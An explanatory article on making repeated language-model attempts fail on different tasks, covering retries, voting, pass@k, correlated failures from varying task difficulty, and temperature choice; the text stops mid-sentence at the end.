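# Making repeated AI attempts fail differently: retries, varied prompts, task decomposition, different models and separate agents

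## What it means for repeated attempts to fail differently

A language model given the same task twice may solve it once and fail once. Engineers therefore let systems built on these models try several times, then pick one result or combine them. An older form of this idea is N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced in 1977. In this method, people separately write several programs to the same specification, and the output that the majority of the programs produce is used. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that separate efforts would seldom produce the same fault. Engineers who have an AI system repeat a task hope for much the same thing, since an extra attempt is useful only if it succeeds where the earlier ones failed.

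*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a login program that lets a user in when the password field is empty. Two automatic tests check the repair, one by submitting an empty password and the other by submitting a null one (no value at all). Suppose a coding model repairs the bug in half of its runs. If a second run's result is independent of the first's, both runs fail a quarter of the time, so the chance of at least one working repair rises from 50% to 75%. If the second run repeats the first, the chance stays at 50%.

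### How a model produces an attempt

An attempt is one complete try at a task, ending in an answer, a program or other finished work. It starts from a prompt, which is the text of the task plus any instructions, examples and earlier conversation. The model then writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, software called the decoder picks one token, and the cycle repeats with that token added to the text.

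Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness enters the pick. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support model has four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a question, or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At $T = 1$, their probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. At $T = 0.5$, the first option rises to 86.9%. At $T = 2$, it falls to 45.3%, and denying the request rises to 7.9%. The order of the four options never changes. If a wrong step has the highest score, it is the most likely choice at every temperature, and a higher setting only makes the model choose other steps more often.

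As the temperature approaches zero, the decoder takes the top-scoring token every time, so runs should repeat exactly. In deployed services they sometimes don't, because servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the makeup of the batch can shift the scores slightly and change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Some current models don't let users set the temperature. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature a user sends, and it documents the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. To get more varied attempts from those models, an engineer has to change something other than the temperature.

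The decoder's randomness normally comes from an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence of seemingly random numbers. The same model, prompt, settings and seed reproduce the same text if the numerical conditions also match. This is the replay case in the login example, where the second run adds nothing. A new seed can produce different text, but it is sampled from the same probabilities.

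Much current work goes to agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools and take many steps towards a goal. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, describe coding agents as systems that read files, write and execute code, and invoke command-line tools. In each round, the surrounding software carries out the action in the model's text and adds the result to what the model sees next, so small differences can grow. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a database query asks for accounts with the status "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The queries differ by only a few tokens, but they return different records, and every later step builds on those records. For an agent, one attempt means the whole run.

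### Checking attempts and combining them

A checker is anything that tests whether an attempt is correct. Anthropic sorts checkers into code (such as the two password tests), other models, and people. A selection rule turns several attempts into one output, and three rules cover most cases in practice.

If a checker exists, the system can accept the first attempt that passes. If the checker returns a score instead of a pass or fail, the system usually uses best-of-N, which generates N attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. Either way, one good attempt is enough, as long as the checker identifies it and does not pass a wrong one first. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) expresses the risk of passing a wrong attempt as the checker's false positive rate.

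When nobody can test the answers, the system can take a vote. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes the steps: sample N attempts, extract the final answer from each, group matching answers, and return the answer from the largest group. Voting suits numbers and multiple-choice letters better than programs, because two correct repairs of the login bug will rarely match character for character. A vote over programs has to compare what they do on the same inputs.

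Averaging is the rule for combining numerical estimates, such as how many hours a repair will take. No single estimate has to be right, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

### What the rules would give under independence

Failure independence means that knowing one attempt failed tells you nothing about whether another did. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt at a given task is correct. Under independence all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

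$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The average of this quantity over a set of tasks is called pass@k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the measure to HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) calls it coverage and equates it with performance under a perfect checker. Coverage is the share of tasks on which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

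Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so evaluators estimate coverage from a larger batch. They run $n$ attempts at a task, count the $c$ that pass, and ask how likely a random handful of $k$ from that batch would be to contain no passing attempt. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard estimator:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If three of ten attempts pass, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only failures, so the estimated chance that at least one of five attempts passes is 91.7%. Putting 3/10 straight into the earlier formula would give 83.2%. The longer calculation is needed because that shortcut's estimate is too low on average over many batches.

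A vote asks for more, since correct attempts have to outnumber wrong ones. For an odd number $k$ of attempts at a question with two possible answers, the chance of a correct majority is a binomial sum, which *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses to motivate a vote among three classifiers:

$$\sum_{i=\lceil k/2\rceil}^{k}\binom{k}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{k-i}$$

For $p = 0.7$ and $k = 5$, the three terms (three, four or five correct) are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 0.837. Five attempts at the two success rates compare as follows:

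| Chance that one attempt is correct | At least one of five correct | Majority of five correct | All five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.9% | 50.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.7 | 99.8% | 83.7% | 16.8% |

For the login bug, five independent runs and a reliable checker raise the success rate from 50% to almost 97%, while a majority vote over five yes-or-no answers at the same success rate leaves it at 50%. When each attempt is right less than half the time, voting lowers the success rate. At $p = 0.3$, the majority is right only 16.3% of the time, although at least one of the five attempts is right 83.2% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a larger jury is more reliable and approaches certainty, but if they are more often wrong, the best jury is a single person.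 Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because wrong attempts may scatter while correct ones agree, and the largest group can then win with less than half the votes. For such questions, the binomial sum is a lower bound on the vote's success rate.

The last column of the table shows what Anthropic calls pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. It matters to a customer who receives every run unchecked and so gets no benefit from the 96.9%.

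Independence also affects how strongly agreement suggests that an answer is right. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) derive the chance that a unanimous panel is right. For $k$ independent members, each with accuracy $p$, it is $1/(1+((1-p)/p)^k)$. With five members and $p = 0.7$, the chance is 98.6%. But unanimity alone doesn't show whether the panel is right or wrong, and if the members tend to make the same errors, the 98.6% figure no longer holds.

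Averaging independent estimates can reduce the size of the error. If $k$ estimates have independent errors that centre on zero, each with variance $\sigma^2$, their mean has variance $\sigma^2/k$. For example, if five estimates of a repair time each have a typical error of ten hours, their average has a typical error of about four and a half hours. But if all five leave out the same two days of testing, the average does too, and adding more estimates with the same omission won't correct it.

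### Different wording, different approach, different failures

People often judge whether attempts are diverse by reading them, which can confuse two kinds of diversity. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes surface-level diversity, which is variation in wording, notation, formatting or layout, from approach-level diversity, which is variation in strategy. Rewriting $y = mx + b$ as $mx - y + b = 0$ changes only the surface. Two solutions to a mathematical problem differ in approach if they use different tools (such as algebra and geometry), set the problem up differently, or view it from different perspectives (such as coordinates and classical geometric proof).

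A difference in approach is closer to what an engineer wants, but it doesn't guarantee that attempts fail differently. Lee and colleagues define it over correct solutions only, so their measure doesn't directly show which attempts fail together. In the login bug, one attempt might add a check to the login form, while another puts the check in the code that queries the user database. If both checks reject only the empty string, both let the null password through, and the second attempt has added nothing despite its different design. Two Python repairs can also look nearly the same and get different results. Suppose the first checks whether the password equals an empty string, the second checks whether it is missing or empty in any form, and the rest of the code is identical. Only the second passes the null test.

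What helps is failure on different tasks, and that shows only in the results. Suppose two attempts each fail on 50 of 100 bugs. If the failures are independent, about 25 bugs defeat both attempts, and the pair covers 75. If the failures coincide, the pair covers 50. If the second attempt fails only where the first succeeded, the pair covers all 100, so independence is not even the best case. The share of tasks on which every attempt is wrong is the co-failure rate, β, which here is 25%, 50% or zero. The error correlation, ρ, expresses the same overlap relative to chance. Researchers use several versions of it. For two attempts with the same failure rate $q$, a simple one is

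$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{both wrong})-q^2}{q(1-q)}$$

which gives 0, 1 and −1 for the three cases. At ρ = 0.6 both attempts fail on 40 of the 100 bugs, and the second one rescues 10 instead of 25.

When several attempts fail from the same cause, engineers call it a common-mode failure. The cause can lie outside the model. Anthropic mentions a problem from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests look in one particular place, a correct script can fail. Every attempt that saves its script elsewhere fails for the same reason, regardless of its wording or approach.

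Attempts can also be independent in a weaker sense, given the task. When two runs with separate seeds attempt one particular bug, knowing the outcome of the first doesn't help predict the outcome of the second. Across a collection of bugs, the runs may still tend to fail on the same ones, because some bugs are harder than others. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) makes this distinction for panels of models that grade text. It counts only the dependence that remains after accounting for the difficulty of each item as excess.

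### Five ways to vary the attempts

Engineers have five main ways to make attempts differ, and they can combine them, as when each of several agents runs on a different model. Anthropic distinguishes "voting", which runs one task several times, from "sectioning", which breaks the task into independent subtasks. Sectioning is a form of decomposition, so the system attempts and checks subtasks instead of the whole task. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* describes separate agents that receive the same or related work and don't hand work to one another, with a final step that combines their outputs. An ensemble is a set of models whose answers to the same task are combined. Forced diversity means requiring attempts to use different methods instead of hoping that separate attempts will differ. An engineer can impose it through the prompt or through the strategy each agent receives.

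| Method | What it changes | What it leaves the same |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | The random draws that pick each token | The model, the prompt, the task statement and the checker |
| Varied prompt | The wording, the examples or the strategy that the prompt asks for | The model and all it learned in training, the facts of the task, the checker |
| Decomposition | The unit of work: each part gets its own prompt and can get its own check | Usually the model, and the division into parts, which every part inherits |
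| Different models | The trained network, and with it some of the training data and methods | The task statement, the checker, usually the prompt, and any training data that the models have in common |
| Separate agents | The path through the task: files opened, tools called, intermediate results, and the strategy if the engineer assigns one | The task statement, the checker, usually the tools, and the model unless the engineer changes it too |

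## Why separate attempts fail on the same tasks

Attempts that are independent on any one task still tend to fail together across a set of tasks, because some tasks are harder than others. How often they fail together depends on how much the difficulty varies.

### Varying difficulty

In the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analyzed this problem for N-version programming, in which an engineer commissions several separate programs to one specification. They treated these programs as random draws from the population of all programs that programmers might write to that specification. For each input $x$, they defined $\theta(x)$ as the proportion of that population that gives a wrong output. The same mathematics fits repeated attempts by a model if tasks replace inputs, so that $\theta(x)$ is the chance that a single attempt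 at task $x$ fails.

Two separate attempts at task $x$ both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$, which is independence given the task. Averaging $\theta(x)^2$ over the tasks gives the share on which both fail. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, write the result as a sum of two terms:

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Here $E$ is the average over tasks, and $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance, which measures how widely difficulty spreads around its average. Assuming independence and squaring the average failure rate gives only the first term. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if all tasks are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee prove that this is the only case in which failures are independent across tasks.

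Two coins can illustrate the effect. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally likely and both coins are always under the same one, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails on 26% of tosses instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

The gap is small because 40% and 60% are close together. Suppose instead that a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, so under independence two attempts would both fail on 25% of tasks, but they actually both fail on 41%. Five attempts all fail on 29.5% of tasks, compared with 3.1% under independence. Almost all of these failures come from the hard half, where five attempts in a row fail 59% of the time. The engineer would need 27 attempts, rather than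 five, to get the failure rate below 3.1%.

The first attempt at a randomly chosen task has a 50% chance of failing. If it fails, there is a 90% chance that the task belongs to the hard half, so the chance that the next attempt also fails rises to 82%. The first failure is evidence that the task is hard, but it doesn't cause the second failure.

Programs with a low failure rate can still fail together, because joint failure depends on how much the failure rate varies between inputs. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of uses. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of uses (0.58% squared), but the true rate is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. Adding the second program removes only about a third of the failures, because nearly all of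 them come from a few inputs that most programs fail on.

Eckhardt and Lee ran a similar calculation for majority votes among programs that each fail on about one input in 5,000. Bringing the system's failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but 17 under the spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed. They had no data on how difficulty really varies, so the 17 is only an illustration. Soon afterwards, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written programs and found many more joint failures than independence would predict.

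### Hard tasks and voting

An extra attempt can never reduce coverage, but extra attempts can make a majority vote less accurate on a hard task, because they add more wrong votes than right ones. Eckhardt and Lee count a voting system as failed when a majority of its versions fail. As the number of voters grows, the vote becomes almost certainly right on tasks where $\theta(x)$ is below one half and almost certainly wrong where it is above one half.

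Suppose a model is always right on 40% of its yes-or-no questions and wrong 60% of the time on each of the others. A single attempt is right 64% of the time, but a majority vote of five is right only 59% of the time, and a very large vote 40% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy because Condorcet's condition, that each voter be right more often than not, has to hold for each question, and here it fails on 60% of them. At least one of five attempts is right on 95% of the questions, so an engineer should keep adding attempts if a reliable checker is available, and make only one if the alternative is a vote.

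An intermediate number of voters can also be best. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's numerical cases, the failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises slowly as more are added. They also prove that if no input has $\theta(x)$ above one half, a majority vote is on average at least as good as a single version. The risk that voting makes results worse is smaller on questions with many possible answers.

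### Using methods with different weaknesses

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, every attempt comes from the same population and so finds the same tasks hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that restriction. They considered versions that different methodologies produce, for example because one team must use a different programming language or testing regime from another. Each methodology then has its own difficulty function. For one attempt by method A and one by method B, the share of tasks on which both fail is

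$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance measures whether tasks that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case both methods fail together less often than independent attempts would. Littlewood and Miller call this "better than independent failure behavior".

The table continues the earlier example. Method A fails on 10% of attempts at the first half of the tasks and 90% of attempts at the second half. Each row pairs Method A with a different partner.

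| Partner for method A | Partner's failure rate in each half | Both fail, first half | Both fail, second half | Both fail, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A again | 10%, 90% | 1% | 81% | 41% |
| Same weakness, but milder | 30%, 70% | 3% | 63% | 33% |
| No particular weakness | 50%, 50% | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| Opposite weakness | 90%, 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Poor at everything | 90%, 90% | 9% | 81% | 45% |

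Each of the first four partners is right half the time on average, yet the joint failure rate ranges from 41% down to 9%. The 9% is theoretically possible, but engineers shouldn't plan on it. In a later paper, *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood (1996) says the covariance is likely not to be negative in practice. Most changes of method probably achieve something closer to the second row, where the partner struggles with the same tasks but somewhat less. Even that partner solves more of the tasks that method A fails than repeating method A does.

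Littlewood also says that forcing diversity guarantees an improvement over a single population, "all other things being equal", and the last row of the table shows why he needs the qualification. A partner that fails 90% of the time on every task has zero covariance with method A, but the pair does worse than method A tried twice. A weaker claim always holds. The joint failure rate of a mixed pair is at most the average of the rates for A tried twice and B tried twice, because $(\theta_A-\theta_B)^2$ is never negative. An engineer who can't tell which of two methods is better therefore loses nothing on average by using one of each. If the engineer knows that one is much better, repeating it may work best.

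### Failures that no attempt escapes

In the example where half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the joint failure rate falls slowly but eventually approaches zero, because even the hard tasks have a 10% success rate. Some tasks have no chance of success. For example, if the answer key for a mathematics problem is wrong, every correct solution fails, however many attempts are made.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes this case with a common-shock model. On a share $\pi$ of tasks, every attempt or model fails together. On the remaining tasks, each one fails independently with probability $\alpha$. The co-failure rate for $m$ attempts is then

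$$\beta(m) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha^m$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows, but the first does not change, so the total never falls below $\pi$ however many attempts are made. Mathematically, this is a special case of varying difficulty in which $\theta(x)$ equals 1 on some tasks and $\alpha$ on all the others.

The next table shows how often all attempts fail in three collections of tasks. A single attempt fails on half the tasks in each collection. In the last column, 10% of tasks fail on every attempt, and each attempt at the rest fails 44.4% of the time.

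| Number of attempts | All tasks equally hard | Half easy, half hard | Common shock on 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 27.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 29.5% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| 50 | almost 0 | 0.3% | 10.0% |

After two attempts, the attempts in the common-shock collection look almost independent. After ten, the collection has practically reached its floor, and the remaining 40 attempts achieve practically nothing. The collection with a hard half looks far worse at first but does better from the sixteenth attempt on. An engineer who measured only pairs of attempts would therefore have picked the wrong collection for a long series of retries.

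### The effective number of attempts

Researchers often summarise overlap between attempts by asking how many independent attempts they are worth. If each pair has error correlation $\rho$, the usual formula is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of independent attempts falls from $k$ to 1 as the correlation $\rho$ between attempts rises from 0 to 1. For any $\rho$ above 0, this number approaches $1/\rho$ as $k$ grows but never exceeds it. Chen measured a correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples of one model, which would make any number of samples equivalent to at most 1.25 independent ones.

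The formula is exact for averages. If $k$ estimates each have error variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, their mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

This equals $\sigma^2/k_{\text{eff}}$, the variance of the mean of $k_{\text{eff}}$ independent estimates. In the earlier example, each of the five repair-time estimates has a typical error of ten hours. If their errors were independent, the average would have a typical error of about 4.5 hours. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to about 7.7 hours, and adding more estimates can never bring it below about 7.1.

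Putting the effective number into the formula for coverage can greatly overestimate or underestimate how often all attempts fail. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this adjustment in *UpSkill*, a method for training models to give more varied answers, to explain why similar attempts add little to pass@k, and they call it heuristic and crude. In the last table, the collection with a hard half has a correlation of 0.64, so 50 attempts have an effective number of about 1.5. The formula then predicts that all 50 fail on about 34% of tasks, but the true figure is 0.3%. The common-shock collection in the same table has a correlation of only 0.11, so 50 attempts have an effective number of 7.8. The formula then gives a joint failure rate of about 0.5%, but the true figure is 10%.

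If repeated answers to the same prompt come from separate random draws, their outcomes on that prompt are independent, even when the texts are nearly the same. Similar texts are a sign that $\theta(x)$ may be close to 0 or 1 for that prompt. Shah and colleagues describe repeated answers to an identical prompt as often strongly correlated, but the correlation in the formula appears only when someone compares outcomes across many prompts.

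### Why pairwise figures don't settle the matter

The effective number of independent models is calculated from how often pairs of models fail together, so no version of the formula can show how often all of them fail on the same task. Suppose three models each fail on 20 of 100 tasks, and each pair fails together on 10. Every pair then has an error correlation of 0.375, but all three models could fail together on anywhere from 0 to 10 tasks.

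Let $t$ be the number of tasks on which all three err. Each pair errs without the third model on $10-t$ tasks. Subtracting the overlaps from a model's 20 errors leaves $t$ tasks on which that model errs alone. None of these counts can be negative, so $t$ can be anything from 0 to 10. The two extremes look like this:

| Out of 100 tasks | $t=0$ | $t=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | 70 | 60 |
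| Exactly one wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly two wrong | 30 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 10 |
| At least one right (coverage) | 100 | 90 |
| Majority right | 70 | 90 |

With a perfect checker, the set with $t=0$ solves every task. With a vote instead, it fails on 30 tasks, more than any of its models fails on alone. The other set has lower coverage, but its vote fails on only 10 tasks. In general, a vote fails on $30-2t$ tasks, so each additional task that defeats all three models reduces coverage by one task and increases the number the vote gets right by two. A vote does better when errors are concentrated on a few tasks, because wrong answers then outvote correct ones on fewer tasks. This may be part of why Littlewood and Miller could find an optimal way to allocate methods for certain systems in which one working version is enough, but no simple counterpart for systems that need two out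 of three.

Chen proves the general point with a similar construction, using a classical fact about probabilities. For three models whose errors follow a symmetrical pattern, the shares of tasks on which none, one, two or all three are wrong describe that pattern completely. These four shares must add up to one, match the models' error rate, and match the rate at which pairs err together. That gives three equations for four unknowns, so the co-failure rate, which is the share of tasks on which all three are wrong, can still vary within a range. Adding models whose errors are independent extends the argument to larger sets.

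His example is more extreme than the one above. Each of the three models is wrong on half the tasks, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, so the errors of any two models are independent, with zero correlation. But all three could be wrong together on none of the tasks or on 25% of them. If the errors of all three were fully independent, the figure would be 12.5%.

Retries of one model leave less room for this, because the attempts are independent given the task. If each attempt still fails on 20% of tasks and two attempts both fail on 10%, the share of tasks on which three retries all fail must be between 5% and 8.75%. The range matters more with more attempts. Two collections of tasks fit these figures. In the first, attempts fail half the time on 40% of tasks and never fail on the rest. In the second, attempts always fail on 8.6% of tasks and fail one time in eight on the rest.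 Both have a pairwise correlation of 0.375, but ten retries all fail on 0.04% of tasks in the first collection and 8.6% in the second.

Analysts who have only the correlation between pairs of models often assume how failures are shared across larger groups. A common choice, the single-factor Gaussian copula, treats shared difficulty as one hidden quantity with a bell-shaped distribution. Chen shows that if a common shock causes the shared failures, the copula gives the right co-failure rate for two models but increasingly underestimates it as models are added, because its prediction goes to zero while the true rate levels off at $\pi$. He reports the same kind of underestimate in tests of current models on open-ended mathematics. Analysts can avoid the assumption by recording every model's result on every task and counting the tasks that all of them got wrong.

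### What this means for plain retry

Eckhardt and Lee built their theory for human programmers, and it assumes that attempts at a given task are independent of each other. Plain retries of a language model meet this assumption better than human programmers' work does. Littlewood and colleagues note that even advocates of separate development might regard such independence as an unrealisable ideal. For a language model, it follows from how the decoder works, provided that each attempt has its own seed and no attempt sees another's output. If a coding agent reads notes from an earlier run, the two runs are no longer independent, because a mistake in the notes can carry over.

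Repeated attempts by an AI model may be more like identical hardware components than like programs written by separate programmers. Littlewood describes a model of such components that Hughes published in 1987. An emergency cooling system, for example, might have two pumps of the same design and need only one to work. A given program always fails on the same inputs, but a pump may fail today in conditions in which it started yesterday, much as an AI model may fail on one run and succeed on the next. If each pump has a 10% chance of failing whatever the conditions, both fail 1% of the time. If instead 10% of conditions stop every pump of that design and the others stop none, both fail 10% of the time, so adding the second pump doesn't help.

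Plain retries have the same weakness as the pumps. Every attempt at a task has the same $\theta(x)$, so the term added to the independent prediction is a variance, which can't be negative. Retries therefore do no better than independence across tasks would suggest. They work well on tasks with a moderate chance of success and poorly on the hardest. If a model fails on a task 99% of the time, ten attempts all fail 90% of the time, and a hundred all fail 37% of the time.

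Retrying makes difficulty much easier to measure. Littlewood and colleagues consider $\theta(x)$ practically impossible to estimate for ordinary software, because that would take many separately developed programs. With a model, an engineer can run the same task 50 times and count the failures. In the example with an easy and a hard half, even three straight failures by method A on a new task make it 99.9% likely that the task belongs to the hard half. A fourth try with method A would then succeed about 10% of the time, compared with about 90% for a method with the opposite weakness and about 30% for one with a milder form of the same weakness.

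## Retrying the same model with the same prompt

A plain retry changes only the random draws, so every fresh attempt at a task has the same chance of success, even though the text nearly always changes. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes an experiment with 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. The researchers sampled five answers per prompt in one run and 150 in another, then paired 28,470 answers from the first run with answers to the same prompts from the second. The two answers were identical in only 181 pairs for a Qwen model and 11 for a Gemma model.

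Retrying the same prompt changes the wording of an answer much more often than it changes whether the answer succeeds. The experiment looked for prompts on which a model fails in none of five answers but in at least one of 150. If a model fails on a prompt 1% of the time, five answers have a 95% chance of containing no failures, and 150 answers have a 78% chance of containing at least one. The same calculation applies to rare successes.

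At temperature zero there are no random draws, so a retry adds very little. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) covers 1,500 runs per model on tasks that require calling a software tool. It concludes that repeated runs at this setting give almost no new information after a small first check, and that evaluators should spend the money on changing prompts, auditing the grader or adding tasks.

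### Fresh retries and retries that see the failure

A fresh retry starts from the original prompt and contains nothing from the earlier attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a coding agent's run can leave side effects behind, so the engineer also has to reset the files and the rest of the environment. Otherwise, the second run might start from a half-finished repair left by the first.

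The alternative is to add the failed attempt and its error message to the prompt. How much this helps depends on the message. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on coding tasks that need new or recently changed library functions. In one example failure, the model gave a SciPy function an argument called "axis", which the function doesn't accept, and Python's error message named the argument. With this message in the prompt, the model can drop the argument on its second attempt. In another, the model built a list by hand when it should have used a particular library class. The test's message for such cases is only that the code did not call the target, and it doesn't name the target.

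The failed attempt also becomes part of the model's context, which can anchor the retry to the same plan. Suppose a model tries to fix the login bug by changing the login form, but the fault is in the code that queries the user database. With the first repair and the failed test in its context, the model may keep adjusting the form. A fresh retry without them might also fail, but it has another chance of starting in the right file.

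Fresh retries and retries with feedback are best compared on tasks where the first attempt failed, since only those tasks need a second. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard half, a first attempt succeeds 50% of the time, but a fresh retry after one failure succeeds only 18% of the time, so a retry with feedback only has to beat 18%. The two can also be combined by starting several fresh attempts and letting each one see its own errors for a few rounds. The formula $1-(1-p)^k$ then applies to the separate starts, not to the rounds within them.

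### How coverage grows with more attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) made it widely known that coverage grows with repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software bugs, an open model solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt each and 56% with 250. Current models solve far more on the first attempt, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but the shape of the curve still needs an explanation. On any single task, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially, because each attempt multiplies it by the same factor, yet coverage of the whole benchmark rose much more slowly.

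Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the slow growth to the spread of success rates between tasks. If enough tasks have very low success rates, the share of unsolved tasks follows a power law, which means that it falls in proportion to $k^{-b}$ for some constant $b$. A simple case shows why. Suppose the success rates $p$ have the density $b\,p^{b-1}$, which for $b<1$ puts many tasks close to zero. Averaging the chance of $k$ failures over all the tasks gives

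$$\int_0^1 b\,p^{b-1}(1-p)^k\,dp\;\approx\;\Gamma(b+1)\,k^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma(b+1)$ is a constant close to 1. After $k$ attempts, the tasks with success rates well above $1/k$ are nearly all solved, and what remains is mostly the group below $1/k$, which shrinks only as fast as the density allows.

With $b=1/2$, a tenth of the tasks have a success rate below 1%, and a single attempt succeeds a third of the time on average. The table compares this collection with one in which every task has a success rate of one third.

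| Attempts | Unsolved if all tasks are equally hard | Unsolved if success rates are spread out ($b=1/2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27.0% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 2.8% |

In the last column, halving the unsolved share always takes about four times as many attempts, so the first few attempts reduce it far more per attempt than later ones do. Whether more attempts are worth it depends on the price of an attempt and the value of a solution.

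Extrapolating such a curve is risky because it may flatten out. If a model fails a task 50 times in a row, its success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 6%. A benchmark with many such tasks may follow the power law for thousands more attempts, or it may already be near the floor of the common-shock model. The only way to find out is to run more attempts on those tasks.

Evaluators also have to count attempts correctly. Jiang and colleagues argue that current benchmarks for coding agents misuse the pass@k estimator by entering the number of unit tests instead of the number of separate runs. The misused formula gives a pass@5 of 97.6% for a program that passes four of its ten tests, and 100% for one that passes two of five. Both programs are broken, and because all the tests examine the same attempt, these figures don't measure how likely another run is to succeed. Their demonstration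 uses synthetic agents, so it shows that the arithmetic is wrong but not how common the mistake is.

Attempts at open mathematics problems can be so expensive that evaluators make only one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 problems from a list of open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems tested solved none. Each system had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, according to the results page of Epoch AI (2026), the research institute behind the benchmark. One attempt at all 68 problems therefore costs up to $20,400 per model, and ten attempts at each would cost up to $204,000.

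The same page lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved since the benchmark began. The rise from two to 17 doesn't show the effect of more attempts alone, because Epoch AI counts every solution by anyone, with or without AI. The 17 can therefore include work by people, other models, larger budgets and different prompts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents the fixed budget as a way to make an informal yardstick more rigorous. The official runs do allow a fair comparison between models, but measuring what retries add would take repeated official runs by the same model. Even then, each run would count as one attempt, although an agent that works for 72 hours can try and discard many proofs before it submits one.

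### Choosing a temperature

A model's success rate on a task depends partly on the temperature. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured this in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* for four open models with up to 20 billion parameters. The tasks were programming problems, mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe. They ran each model on each question at 16 or more temperature settings (38 at most), the lowest being 0.075 and the highest 4.2, and usually collected 1,500 answers per setting.

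Nearly all the success curves had a single peak, and they came in two shapes. At temperature zero the model always gives the same answer, so its success rate on a question is either 100% or zero. If that answer is right, randomness can only lower the success rate, and the curve falls from 100% towards zero. If it is wrong, the curve starts at zero, rises to a peak at some positive temperature and then falls as the output turns into nonsense. Many easy questions of this second kind peak at a temperature very close to zero, because a little randomness is enough to move the model off its wrong answer.

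The best temperature therefore differs between questions, which suggests spreading the attempts over several temperatures. To find the best possible spread, Orly and colleagues choose a short list of candidate temperatures and let $p_{ij}$ be the success rate on question $i$ at temperature $j$. With $k_j$ attempts at each temperature, the share of $n$ questions on which everything fails is

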